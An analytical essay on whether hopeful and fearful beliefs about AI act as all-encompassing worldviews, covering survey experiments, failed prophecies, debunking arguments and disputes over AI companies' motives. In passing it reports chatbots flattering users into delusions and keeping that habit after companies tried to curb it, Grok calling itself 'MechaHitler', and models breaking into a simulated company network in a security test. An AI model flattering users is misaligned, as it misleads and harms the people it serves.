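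In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this result narrowly missed significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such fall, and people across all the groups thought immediate harms more likely than extinction.

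Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, said he had been wrong to make the distraction argument. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him and argues that learning of one reason to fear AI rarely makes the others seem less frightening. A commenter objected that the result may hold only for people with a passing interest, because committed members of each camp do dismiss the other's concerns. Another pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi had not shown the reverse, that worry about present harms leaves fear of extinction intact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that talk of extinction could still affect funding and regulators' attention. That possibility doesn't bear on Krier's claim, which is about individuals.

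The experiments are evidence against a simple trade-off between worries. They don't test whether fear of AI replaces fear of something else, such as war, and reading five headlines is very different from devoting one's life to a cause. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants how important they found other societal issues, which is closer to Krier's claim, but their article does not report the results.

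### What activists did before AI

Ordinary people who worry about AI may be a poor guide to the people Krier described. In a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named it as one of their two most important issues, according to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). A quarter of all voters expected extinction but ranked other issues higher. Most of the available surveys are about people like these, who hold the belief but aren't devoted to it.

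The life histories of committed activists would be better evidence, but nobody seems to have collected them systematically. A researcher could ask several hundred campaigners and several hundred accelerationists what they cared about in the five years before they took up AI. The study would also need their siblings or former colleagues as a comparison group, because many people support some cause in their twenties and most never join a campaign about AI.

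A campaigner who had moved from animal rights to climate change and then to AI would look like one of Hoffer's true believers, though she might have had good reasons for each change. An effective altruist who used to raise money for malaria nets, for example, may have compared the two problems and decided that AI was more urgent. To distinguish the two kinds of campaigner, the researcher could ask what would make them change causes again, and whether the earlier cause had taken up as much of their lives. A campaigner who had never joined a movement before would be evidence against the idea that something else could easily take AI's place, unless she had been just as devoted to her career or her church. Many of the youngest campaigners would have no earlier adult life to report.

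People who have left the movement would be more informative, because their lives are the closest available evidence of how campaigners would live without AI. If Krier is right, a campaigner who stops believing in the danger should soon become as absorbed in something else. It would count against his claim if she went back to teaching chemistry, saw her old friends again and worried no more than her colleagues.

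## Grand narratives that are true, and what believing them does

The philosopher Henry Shevlin agreed with Krier's post in a reply, but added that grand narratives are often just true. His examples were COVID, the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis, the fear of nuclear war and the two world wars. A Londoner in 1940 might have thought about the war all day, and the bombs falling on her street would be enough to explain this without a religion-shaped void.

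Shevlin and Krier are colleagues, and Shevlin was not writing as an opponent. Shevlin has been a philosopher at Google DeepMind since May 2026, according to Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role*. On his website, he calls himself a "Congenital AI optimist". If the joke is accurate, he was optimistic before he had evidence, and Krier suspects roughly the same of other people with strong views on AI.

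Krier answered that the events on Shevlin's list had also led to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and group identities. He added that something can be a big deal without shaping how people see everything. During the pandemic, for example, a nurse could think COVID was the most serious thing she had faced at work without choosing her friends by whether they wore masks.

### Disasters that came and disasters that didn't

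Most of Shevlin's examples, such as the attacks of 11 September, had already happened, so nobody needed a forecast to believe in them. The hopeful and fearful stories about AI mostly concern things that haven't happened yet, so it would be fairer to compare them with predictions of catastrophe. Of Shevlin's examples, the fear of nuclear war fits best.

Nuclear war also comes first on the list of failed predictions in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which collects popular forecasts that industrial technology would soon destroy civilisation. Pollution, the exhaustion of resources, overpopulation and global warming follow, and the fear of AI comes last. Shevlin can count the nuclear story as true because the missiles existed and could have killed a large part of humanity, while Palladium can count it as false because the war never came.

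A list of failed predictions is biased, though, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it. Fear may also have led people to prevent some of the predicted disasters. Neither list shows how likely the stories about AI are to be true. Shevlin's examples do show that a story's size is a poor reason to reject it, but Krier had set accuracy aside and never gave that reason.

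### Stakes and reach

Krier's answer depends on distinguishing a belief's stakes from its reach. The stakes are how much would change, and for how many people, if the belief were true. The reach is how much of life a person interprets through it. A belief becomes a lens when its reach far exceeds what its stakes justify.

That last condition matters because high stakes justify applying a belief to some other subjects. Someone who expects AGI within five years has good reason to rethink her pension, her career and her children's education. Suppose an interviewer asks the civil servant from the earlier example about twenty subjects, and she brings up AGI on twelve. A colleague who expects AGI just as soon but isn't attached to the idea brings it up on seven. The stakes explain seven of her twelve answers, and the other five are a rough measure of how much her attachment leads her to see other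 subjects in terms of AGI.

Such a colleague would be hard to find, so the interviewer might instead ask the interviewee to explain the connection. If she says that football is pointless because everyone may be dead in five years, she has given an argument, but not a very good one, because people with a terminal illness often keep watching football.

Stakes and reach can combine in four ways.

| | Narrow reach | Wide reach |
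|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | A virologist who spent 2020 working on a vaccine and her evenings playing cards; the safety researcher who sings in a choir | A man who judged friends, films and restaurants by their attitude to COVID; the activist who used to teach chemistry |
| **Low stakes** | A cook who prefers gas to electric hobs; the programmer who expects AI to reduce bugs | A resident who blames a new one-way street for everything wrong with his town; a critic who thinks AI is a passing fad but sees AI hype everywhere |

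Shevlin's examples show that some high-stakes beliefs are true. Krier's remark about totalizing narratives concerns beliefs that are used to explain many things. Both could be right, since a belief about the fate of the species could be true and important and still be a lens through which people interpret everything else.

The critic in the bottom right corner believes AI is unimportant. He has no grand story in which it saves or destroys the world, so he doesn't quite fit Krier's description. But AI still matters to him. He can't watch a film without looking for signs that a machine wrote it, and he has fallen out with his brother over a chatbot.

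### The rabbit and the duck

In *“AI will kill everyone” is not an argument. It’s a worldview*, the journalist Sigal Samuel (2025) compared two stories about AI for Vox and found it hard to think about both at once. In one, AI is a normal technology, about as important as electricity, and society adapts to it. The other comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everybody. Yudkowsky put the odds at 99.5 per cent. Soares objected even to the word "risk", arguing that people in a car heading for a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

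Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually weigh an argument against its counterargument. This time she found each story convincing while she was reading it and lost sight of the other, as people do with the drawing that can look like a rabbit or a duck. "Each one seemed so totalizing," she wrote. She concluded that each was a worldview, made up of assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of prediction and values. Because these parts fit together closely, a reader may not notice that one of them is faulty.

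Samuel uses "totalizing" more narrowly than Krier does. The two stories dominated how she read the evidence about AI, but she does not report that either changed how she saw her friends or her marriage. Similarly, a physicist may struggle to think in terms of two rival theories at once, yet forget both after work.

Surprisingly, Samuel's totalizing stories include a moderate one, the view that AI is a "normal technology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who proposed this view, contrast it with utopian and dystopian visions, which they criticize for treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2025). If Samuel is right, believing that nothing very strange is happening can also shape how a person reads the news.

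Evidence can still help decide between the two stories. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that organisations would keep adopting AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replied with the example of Grok, the chatbot on X. After an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. A chatbot on social media is a poor guide to how fast hospitals will adopt AI, but both sides can measure the speed of adoption.

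Some readers also consider both stories. The journalist Derek Thompson called the "normal" essay one of the wisest things he had read about AI, then asked "But what if it's wrong?" and set out the case for superintelligence.

Yudkowsky has believed both a hopeful and a fearful story about AI. According to Samuel, he first wanted to speed up the creation of superintelligence, then changed his mind after studying how hard it would be to control. AI remained at the centre of his work throughout. Krier could take this as a sign that hope and fear meet the same need, but Yudkowsky may simply have changed his mind because of what he learned, like a doctor who promotes a drug and then campaigns against it after reading the trial results.

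### What AI had done by December 2026

People no longer have to take the importance of AI on faith. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain tools for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

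The effect on the economy has been smaller so far. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, and he called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

This record shows that AI is a big deal, but not that either abundance or extinction is coming. It is also a problem for critics who think AI is a passing fad. If a critic once said that AI would never do original mathematics, and now says that the Riemann hypothesis was never very interesting, he is protecting his view from the evidence.

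### When Prophecy Fails

A failed prediction is a good opportunity to tell people who merely think the stakes are high from people who see their whole lives through a belief. The first group should change their estimate when the evidence goes against them, but the second has much more to lose by giving up the belief.

The classic study of such a failure is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group posing as believers, and some of them were in Martin's house when no saucer arrived.

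Early the next morning, Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because her little group had spread so much light. The psychologists reported that the believers, who had avoided publicity until then, began calling newspapers and seeking converts.

Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. A believer who persuades other people can feel less discomfort, because a belief seems more likely to be true when more people share it. The book gave five conditions for this reaction:

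1. The person is deeply convinced, and the belief affects what she does.
2. She has taken a step for it that is hard to undo.
3. The belief is specific enough for events to refute it.
4. Events do refute it, and she recognises this.
5. Other believers support her.

The invented activist already meets the first, second and fifth conditions. If she also named a date for the catastrophe, the theory would predict that she would campaign harder after the date passed without one.

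But the case in *When Prophecy Fails* may not have happened as the book described. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the flood was due. Martin's chief follower, the doctor Charles Laughead, had announced her prophecy in letters that a magazine printed in September and October.

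Kelly also found that the psychologists had described similar events differently. In early December a cemetery-plot salesman came to Martin's house, and she and a follower spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to him. On 18 December an air force sergeant visited, and Martin lectured him for an hour and a half. The psychologists placed the first visit in a period of little recruiting and presented the second as an example of how hard the group was working to win converts.

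Riecken had an even greater influence on events. The believers thought he had a special spiritual rank and called him "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. "I've cut every bridge. I've turned my back on the world," Laughead told him, adding that he couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken went back inside and announced that his faith had returned. Martin brightened and began to write the message about the light. Some of the best evidence for the theory was therefore a reaction to Riecken, who was one of the theorists.

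The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly adds that later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses did not find the surge in recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts. Scholars may have overestimated how often groups survive a failed prophecy, because collapsed groups are hard to find and study.

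Kelly's evidence about the recruiting and the interference is strong, since much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. His evidence that belief collapsed is weaker because it relies partly on what Martin and Laughead did not write in later years, and people may stay silent about a belief that embarrassed them. Kelly also accepts that the group acted for several days as if the message about the light were true.

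Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in aliens and psychic messages for years. They seem to have kept their worldview even after giving up the prediction. This makes a failed prediction a less reliable test than it appears, because a person can accept that she got the date wrong without changing how she interprets everything else.

### Late forecasts about AI

Some forecasts about AI have already missed their dates. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that deadline passed in 2023. Someone who had believed him could reasonably say that the forecast was late rather than false, because AI was improving quickly by then. Believers in Martin's flood had no similar reason to think it was only late.

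In April 2025 several researchers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI could become all-powerful by 2027 and then wipe out humanity. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, a critic who writes as Internet of Bugs complained that people like them "just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". As evidence, he quoted the researchers' statement that their timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published and had since lengthened a little more.

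That is weak evidence of a lens. A forecaster who refused to change her date after two years of new information would be easier to compare with a prophet. It would be more revealing if she changed her date and nothing else. Someone who said in 2025 that there was no time for ordinary politics, and now expects AGI three years later than she did then, should have become a little more interested in ordinary politics.

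A forecast with no date can avoid this kind of test. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and vague theory, and devote one of their book's three parts entirely to a story about a fictional AI called Sable. The three critics run Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but their objection is fair. If everyone is still alive in 2040, Yudkowsky and Soares could say that nobody has built a superintelligence yet.

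People can check some parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument sooner. They think developers can't reliably control how a model behaves, because training produces something that nobody fully understands. Samuel mentions, as a small example, that chatbots kept flattering people after companies tried to make them do it less. If developers learned to remove such habits easily and completely, Yudkowsky and Soares should become less sure of disaster. If their confidence didn't drop, critics would have better grounds for suspecting that they see the evidence through a lens.

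Suppose the activist and the safety researcher both expect AI to escape human control by the end of 2028, and it doesn't. The researcher lowers her estimate of the danger and starts a longer project. The activist says her campaign has given humanity more time. Her claim might be true, even though it closely resembles Martin's message about the light. An outsider could check whether the campaign had led a government to pass a law or a company to delay a model.

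### What a cause can give people

Krier said that the appetite for grand narratives isn't always a bad thing, and there is some evidence that devotion to a cause is good for people. In *Some Benefits of Being an Activist* (2009), the psychologists Malte Klar and Tim Kasser found that people who were more involved in activism tended to report greater well-being. That may just be because contented people have more energy for campaigning, so Klar and Kasser also ran an experiment. They asked some students to write to their college cafeteria about the ethics of its food, and others to write about things like its taste. Those who wrote about ethics felt more alive and energetic afterwards.

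This suggests that acting on a moral concern can briefly lift a person's mood. It doesn't show what happens to someone who gives up her career for a cause, and campaigning for fairer coffee is less frightening than campaigning against human extinction.

People who work on AI safety sometimes describe what the work gives them much as Krier does. They say they wanted to be part of something greater than themselves, felt lost without it, and were overjoyed to find others who wanted the same. Like Andrew Curran, who said that language models had restored his hope, they describe a need that came before AI. But people who see the work as just a job have less reason to write about it, so these accounts can't show how common the need is.

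The work can also be useful whatever drew someone to it. If an engineer joins a safety team because she is lonely and then finds a dangerous fault in a model, the model's users benefit just as much as if she had joined for purely scientific reasons.

Believing a grand narrative may still make someone's work worse. Someone who is sure that AGI is two years away has little reason to begin research that will take five, and will prefer quick fixes. If AGI then takes fifteen years, their urgency will have harmed their own cause, because nobody will have worked on several of the deeper problems.

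### Distress, lost careers and an attack

The harms to believers are mostly private, so the evidence for them is largely personal accounts. The scientist Michael Nielsen, for example, worked on AI from 2011 to 2015 and later began to doubt that such work was wise. Nielsen (2024) says that an essay on how to live with powerful technology grew out of the resulting personal crisis. His distress came from taking the dangers seriously, and it led him to write about them, so it would be odd to treat it only as a symptom.

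Some people who fear AI have become more fatalistic. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Soares says "We've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. People in AI safety also tell stories of others who worked themselves to exhaustion before the date by which they expected the world to end, then burned out when it passed. Nobody seems to have counted such cases or compared them with burnout among doctors or startup founders, who also work extremely long hours.

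Charles Laughead was fired from a university health centre for promoting Martin's teachings, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter after relatives questioned his sanity. People who give up a job over AI don't necessarily lose as much. A researcher who resigns from a laboratory on principle may find another post within weeks, though a teacher who leaves her profession at forty may find it hard to return.

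Harm from using AI is a separate matter. Samuel describes people whom chatbots flattered into delusions, including believing they were messiahs or had discovered a new kind of mathematics. People like this may believe a grand story about themselves without having any opinion about the future of AI.

In the most serious recent case, prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's Sam Altman at about four in the morning on 10 April 2026. It set fire to an outer gate, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026), and Bloomberg Government's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* alleges that he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck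 the glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

Police found the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home with kerosene, a lighter and a document entitled "Your Last Warning". The document allegedly called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses, according to Local News Matters' *Suspect in attack on Sam Altman's home faces arson, attempted murder charges* (2026). He had written about "our impending extinction", according to court documents quoted by Fortune.

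Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a mental health diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, though his lawyers were not seeking this for now. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

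The prosecution's account of his motive and the defence's account of his illness could both be true. If he wrote the document, it is good evidence that he was thinking about AI. Psychosis might explain why he turned to violence. Neither account shows whether his life lacked purpose before he became afraid of AI.

The attack is also very weak evidence about other people who fear AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its report on the case that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future impact, but generally because of nearer concerns such as jobs and human relationships. Judging by The Argument's poll of voters, tens of millions of Americans do think AI is likely to cause human extinction, and almost none of them have attacked anyone.

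The harm from too much hope would be harder to notice. A man who stops saving for old age because he expects AI to make everybody rich will not appear in any court record, and if he is wrong, he may not find out until he is seventy.

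## What a believer's motives show about the truth of the belief

Krier left open whether strong views about AI are accurate, and a diagnosis like his doesn't refute them, though people often take it as a refutation. How dangerous AI is doesn't depend on whether or why the chemistry teacher fears it, so she could be right even if she fears it because her life lacked purpose.

### Where a belief comes from

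The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a belief is true from its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé said he had found the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but benzene molecules are rings, and other chemists could confirm that without knowing how he got the idea.

In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis named one version of this mistake "Bulverism", after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and hears his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The boy concludes that he never needs to refute anyone, because he can assume that his opponent is wrong and explain what caused the error.

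C. S. Lewis gave the example of a man who believes he has plenty of money in the bank. This may be wishful thinking, but the only way to find out is to check his accounts. His psychology is relevant only if the sums are wrong, when it makes sense to ask why he got them wrong. Checking a view about AI similarly means examining the arguments about how training shapes a model and the results of tests. Krier asked why people hold their views without calling those views wrong, so he avoided what Lewis called Bulverism, which is assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining why they believe it. A reader who treats his post as a refutation makes that mistake.

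Sigmund Freud was far more hostile to religion than Lewis, but he accepted that a belief motivated by a wish could be true. In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), he defined an illusion as a belief that owes much to a wish. His example was a girl of modest family who believes that a prince will come and marry her, which has occasionally happened. Freud thought nobody could prove or refute the central doctrines of religion, but he found it striking that they were exactly what people would want to be true.

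Krier's suspicion fits hopeful beliefs about AI better than fearful ones. Most people would like to live forever, so someone who expects AI to make him immortal has a reason to double-check his reasoning. An activist who fears that AI will kill her children doesn't want that to happen. A critic who thinks a wish produced her belief has to say that she wanted something that came with the fear, such as a purpose. That explanation is possible, but it is more complicated and harder to confirm.

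In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist and philosopher William James objected to doctors who explained away religious experiences, for example by dismissing Saint Paul's vision on the road to Damascus as an epileptic seizure. He replied that every belief, including the atheist's, depends on the state of the believer's body, so having a bodily cause can't count against religious belief in particular. He added that nobody rejects a finding in engineering because the engineer is neurotic. He proposed judging beliefs "by their fruits" rather than "by their roots".

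James counted several things as a belief's fruits, including whether it fits with other things people know and whether it helps them live well. A forecast can help someone live well and still be false. If the activist says AI will escape human control by the end of 2028 and it doesn't, she was wrong, however much good the campaign did her. Only the fit with other knowledge bears on whether her forecast is true.

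### The debunking argument

A more careful critic wouldn't call the activist's belief false, only unjustified. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, and with Krier's void in it the argument runs as follows:

1. She believes that AI is very dangerous because she needs meaning.
2. A need for meaning does not track the truth: she would have it whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. Therefore her belief is unjustified.

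Krier wrote that stories about AI fill a void, which is not quite the claim that the activist's need for meaning produced her belief. A belief can fill a void that did not cause it. For example, a man may take up running on his doctor's advice and find that the running club ends his loneliness. The experiments on other beliefs give only weak and indirect support for the idea that a need for meaning is the cause. Even if the need played some part, the evidence may have played a larger one. It would help to know whether the activist would still be afraid if she were content, and whether she would be if the test results were reassuring.

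The claim that a need for meaning doesn't depend on what is true about AI is more plausible. A lonely person would be just as lonely whether AI was safe or dangerous. But the need might affect only what she studies, not what she concludes. A doctor may go into cancer research because her father died of cancer. Her grief isn't evidence about whether a drug works, but her clinical trial is, so she would be right to believe its result.

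A general need for meaning can't by itself explain why a believer came to fear AI in particular. Evidence may have persuaded her, or perhaps the friends she happened to have. The critic's best point is that if the belief gave her life a direction, she then had less reason to look for its flaws and may have stopped reading once she was satisfied.

Even if the critic is right on both counts, it may not follow that the belief is unjustified. In *You Just Believe That Because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White doubted that learning the cause of a belief undermines its justification as much as people suppose. One of his examples comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford. Cohen noticed that philosophers trained there tended to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it. If he had gone to Harvard, he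 would probably have rejected it too.

White argued that much of the discomfort of learning this comes from the disagreement itself. Able people at Harvard had considered the same question and disagreed with Cohen, and he would have had to take that seriously even if he knew nothing about how either group had formed its opinion. Similarly, many well-informed people think the activist is wrong about AI, which would be a problem for her however fulfilling her life was. Her critics have the same problem, since many well-informed people agree with her.

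The origin of a belief matters most when nothing else supports it. If a hypnotist had planted the activist's fear of AI and she could find no other reason for it, she ought to give it up. She should then return to whatever she would have thought without the hypnosis, which isn't necessarily that AI is safe.

Her need for a cause also matters when other people have only her word to go on. If she tells a neighbour that she has read the research and it is terrifying, the neighbour has to decide how far to trust her. Her need for a cause isn't relevant if she hands over a report on how often a model broke into a test network, because the number of successful runs doesn't depend on who shares the report. Motives can affect which results people publish or pass on, so the neighbour might look for missing results, but the neighbour would then be examining the evidence rather than her motives.

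### What a warning is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much less someone's word should count when their motive is suspect. A reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous. Careful people would warn her 60 per cent of the time if it was, and 15 per cent of the time if it wasn't, because they sometimes make mistakes. One of them warns her.

Of 1,000 imagined worlds that fit what she knew beforehand, AI is very dangerous in 200, and she hears a warning in 120 of those. In the other 800, AI isn't very dangerous, but she still hears a warning in 120. Half of the 240 warnings come from dangerous worlds, so hearing one should raise her estimate that AI is very dangerous from 20 to 50 per cent.

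Suppose instead that the speaker wants a cause so badly that he would warn her 60 per cent of the time whether or not AI was dangerous. He would warn her in 120 of the 200 dangerous worlds and 480 of the 800 safe ones. Since 120 out of 600 is 20 per cent, her estimate stays the same. His warning is worthless as evidence, so it gives her no reason to think AI is safer than she thought before. Her estimate would fall below 20 per cent only if he were more likely to warn her when AI was safe than when it was dangerous, and a need for meaning wouldn't make him do that.

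Usually she can't tell which kind of speaker she is listening to. If 30 per cent of them would warn her regardless, she hears 228 warnings in the 800 safer worlds, 84 from careful people and 144 from the rest. Adding the 120 from dangerous worlds makes 348 warnings, so her estimate rises to about 34 per cent.

| Speaker | Warns if AI is very dangerous | Warns if it isn't | Her estimate after the warning |
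|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Would warn regardless | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Unknown, with a 30% chance of warning regardless | 60% | 28.5% | 34% |
| Partly swayed by a need for meaning | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Loses money by warning | 30% | 5% | 60% |

The speaker who is only partly swayed is probably the most realistic case. He warns too readily, but he still warns more often when there is something to warn about, so his warnings are slight evidence of danger. The speaker who loses money by warning seldom does it, and would hardly ever do it without good reason, so a motive can strengthen testimony as well as weaken it.

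If two speakers of unknown kind independently warn the reader, her estimate rises to about 53 per cent, slightly higher than a warning from one careful person would justify. But members of a campaign group talk to each other, and if the second speaker is just repeating the first, her estimate should stay at 34 per cent.

Krier's claim bears on the 30 per cent in this example. The size of the discount depends on that figure, and he gave none.

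### The same question for everyone

The motives of people who are hopeful about AI need the same scrutiny. Suppose careful people would reassure the reader 60 per cent of the time if AI was safe enough and 15 per cent of the time if it was very dangerous. Reassurance from one of them should lower her estimate of the chance that AI is very dangerous from 20 to about 6 per cent. Reassurance from an investor who would give it 60 per cent of the time in either case should leave her estimate at 20 per cent. If she discounts an activist's fear because it gives the activist a purpose, she can't consistently accept the investor's optimism at face value when his income depends on it.

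Moderates have motives too, although people rarely mention them. A moderate view of AI can be as comfortable as a hopeful or fearful one, and in most workplaces it is better for one's career. An economist who says AI will be about as important as electricity sounds sensible and doesn't have to rethink her retirement plans. A professor who has taught for twenty years that machines can't reason may lose some standing if they can.

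Krier has motives too. He works for an AI company, and anyone would find it flattering to explain both camps from above. These motives don't show that he is wrong about the void, and critics who rejected his claim because of his salary would be making Bulver's mistake.

We can ask everyone the same question and still discount some people's views more than others. Shares worth several million dollars probably influence a person more than a modest salary from a safety charity does, and a salary may influence them more than the pleasure of sounding sensible. How much to discount a person's view depends on how differently they would speak if the facts were different.

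### Andrew Ng on fear and its rewards

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, tried to explain why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction. In "The Psychology of AI Doom," an October 2024 letter in his company's newsletter, *The Batch*, he suggested that they do so partly because of the rewards.

He wrote that large companies had pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including those that release their models openly. Some entrepreneurs had used the dangers to impress investors, arguing that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are an easy way to get attention, and they let a company or a legislator present itself as the rescuer. New rules would also bring customers to businesses that help AI companies comply with them.

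Ng also described how a person can drift toward stronger claims. Someone makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI, gets praise for it, and says something stronger the next time. After a few steps, he feels obliged to stay consistent with what he has already said. This process doesn't require a religion-shaped void, though praise for saving humanity is close to what Kruglanski and colleagues mean by significance. It would also work on people who dismiss the dangers. Ng himself compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars in 2015, so he also has an earlier position to stay consistent with.

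In the letter, Ng treats the extinction scenarios as closer to science fiction than science and then asks why informed people believe them, which is the order Lewis warned against. But he had already taken some interest in the arguments. A year earlier, in The Batch (2023), he reported seeking out people who worried about extinction and asking how they thought it could happen. They mentioned a criminal using AI to make a biological weapon and an AI system inadvertently driving humans to extinction.

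Ng also qualified his diagnosis. He wrote that the motives behind a particular person's actions are "hard to guess", that he usually keeps to the issues for that reason, and that substantive arguments matter most in the end. He disclosed that he strongly favoured open-source AI. A blog about higher education left all of this out when it reposted *The Psychology of AI Doom* in December 2025, but kept the list of incentives. Digg's summary of Krier's post similarly dropped its hedges.

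### Whether the warnings are good for business

The suspicion about money grew in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declined to speculate about what the executives really believed, but argued that talk of extinction was in any case a "highly convenient" way to avoid addressing the harms AI was already doing. She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing across party lines and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. She also acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen during the latest round of warnings, which doesn't help her case.

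Scott Alexander, the blogger who had asked whether everything is a religion, rejected the financial explanation in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Cynics had suggested that the companies might be advertising how powerful their products are, distracting people from nearer harms, or trying to get rules that only a few large firms could meet. Alexander called all of these stories "clearly false".

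His first piece of evidence was a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no link to a company. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. If share prices explained the fear, people without shares should have been less worried.

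Alexander then pointed to people who had left. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Coxon probably gave up millions too. Two of the three scientists known as the godfathers of AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton had worked for Google until he resigned to speak out.

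Some of those still in charge had also worried for a long time. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was discussing the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he hoped the organisations building AI could be brought to cooperate on safety.

This is strong evidence that a wish to raise share prices didn't create the belief, but weaker evidence about how executives use the belief now. A chief executive can have feared AI since 2013 and still choose to say so when it most helps his company, so this evidence doesn't refute Lennard's point about timing.

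The same evidence does not rule out a religion-shaped void. Giving up $2 million for a cause suggests devotion rather than greed, and if Krier were looking for people to whom AI had given a purpose, he might start with those who gave up the most for it. Even so, their word should carry more weight than that of a campaigner who risked nothing, at least if they had worked on the models and knew what they were giving up. Their sacrifice shows that they mean what they say, but whether they are right depends on what they saw.

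### The charge that AI safety is a cult

Other critics in September focused on effective altruism rather than the companies. Members of this movement aim to do the most good and have long worried about AI. Stock (2026), in *The cult of AI armageddon*, described a growing suspicion that the whole worry about AI was a psychological operation. Anthropic had received millions from the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent supporters of the movement, and from the disgraced financier Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz was also an early investor in OpenAI.

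Stock added that effective altruists follow a broadly utilitarian code, which permits an occasional lie for the greater good. If so, that is a better reason to distrust their word than a need for meaning, because a lonely person usually believes what she says. But the accusation is partly self-defeating, because people who would lie to save the world presumably think it needs saving, and so would be exaggerating a danger they believe in. Stock avoids this problem by suggesting that the greater good may include their own fortunes, which makes the alleged motive financial again.

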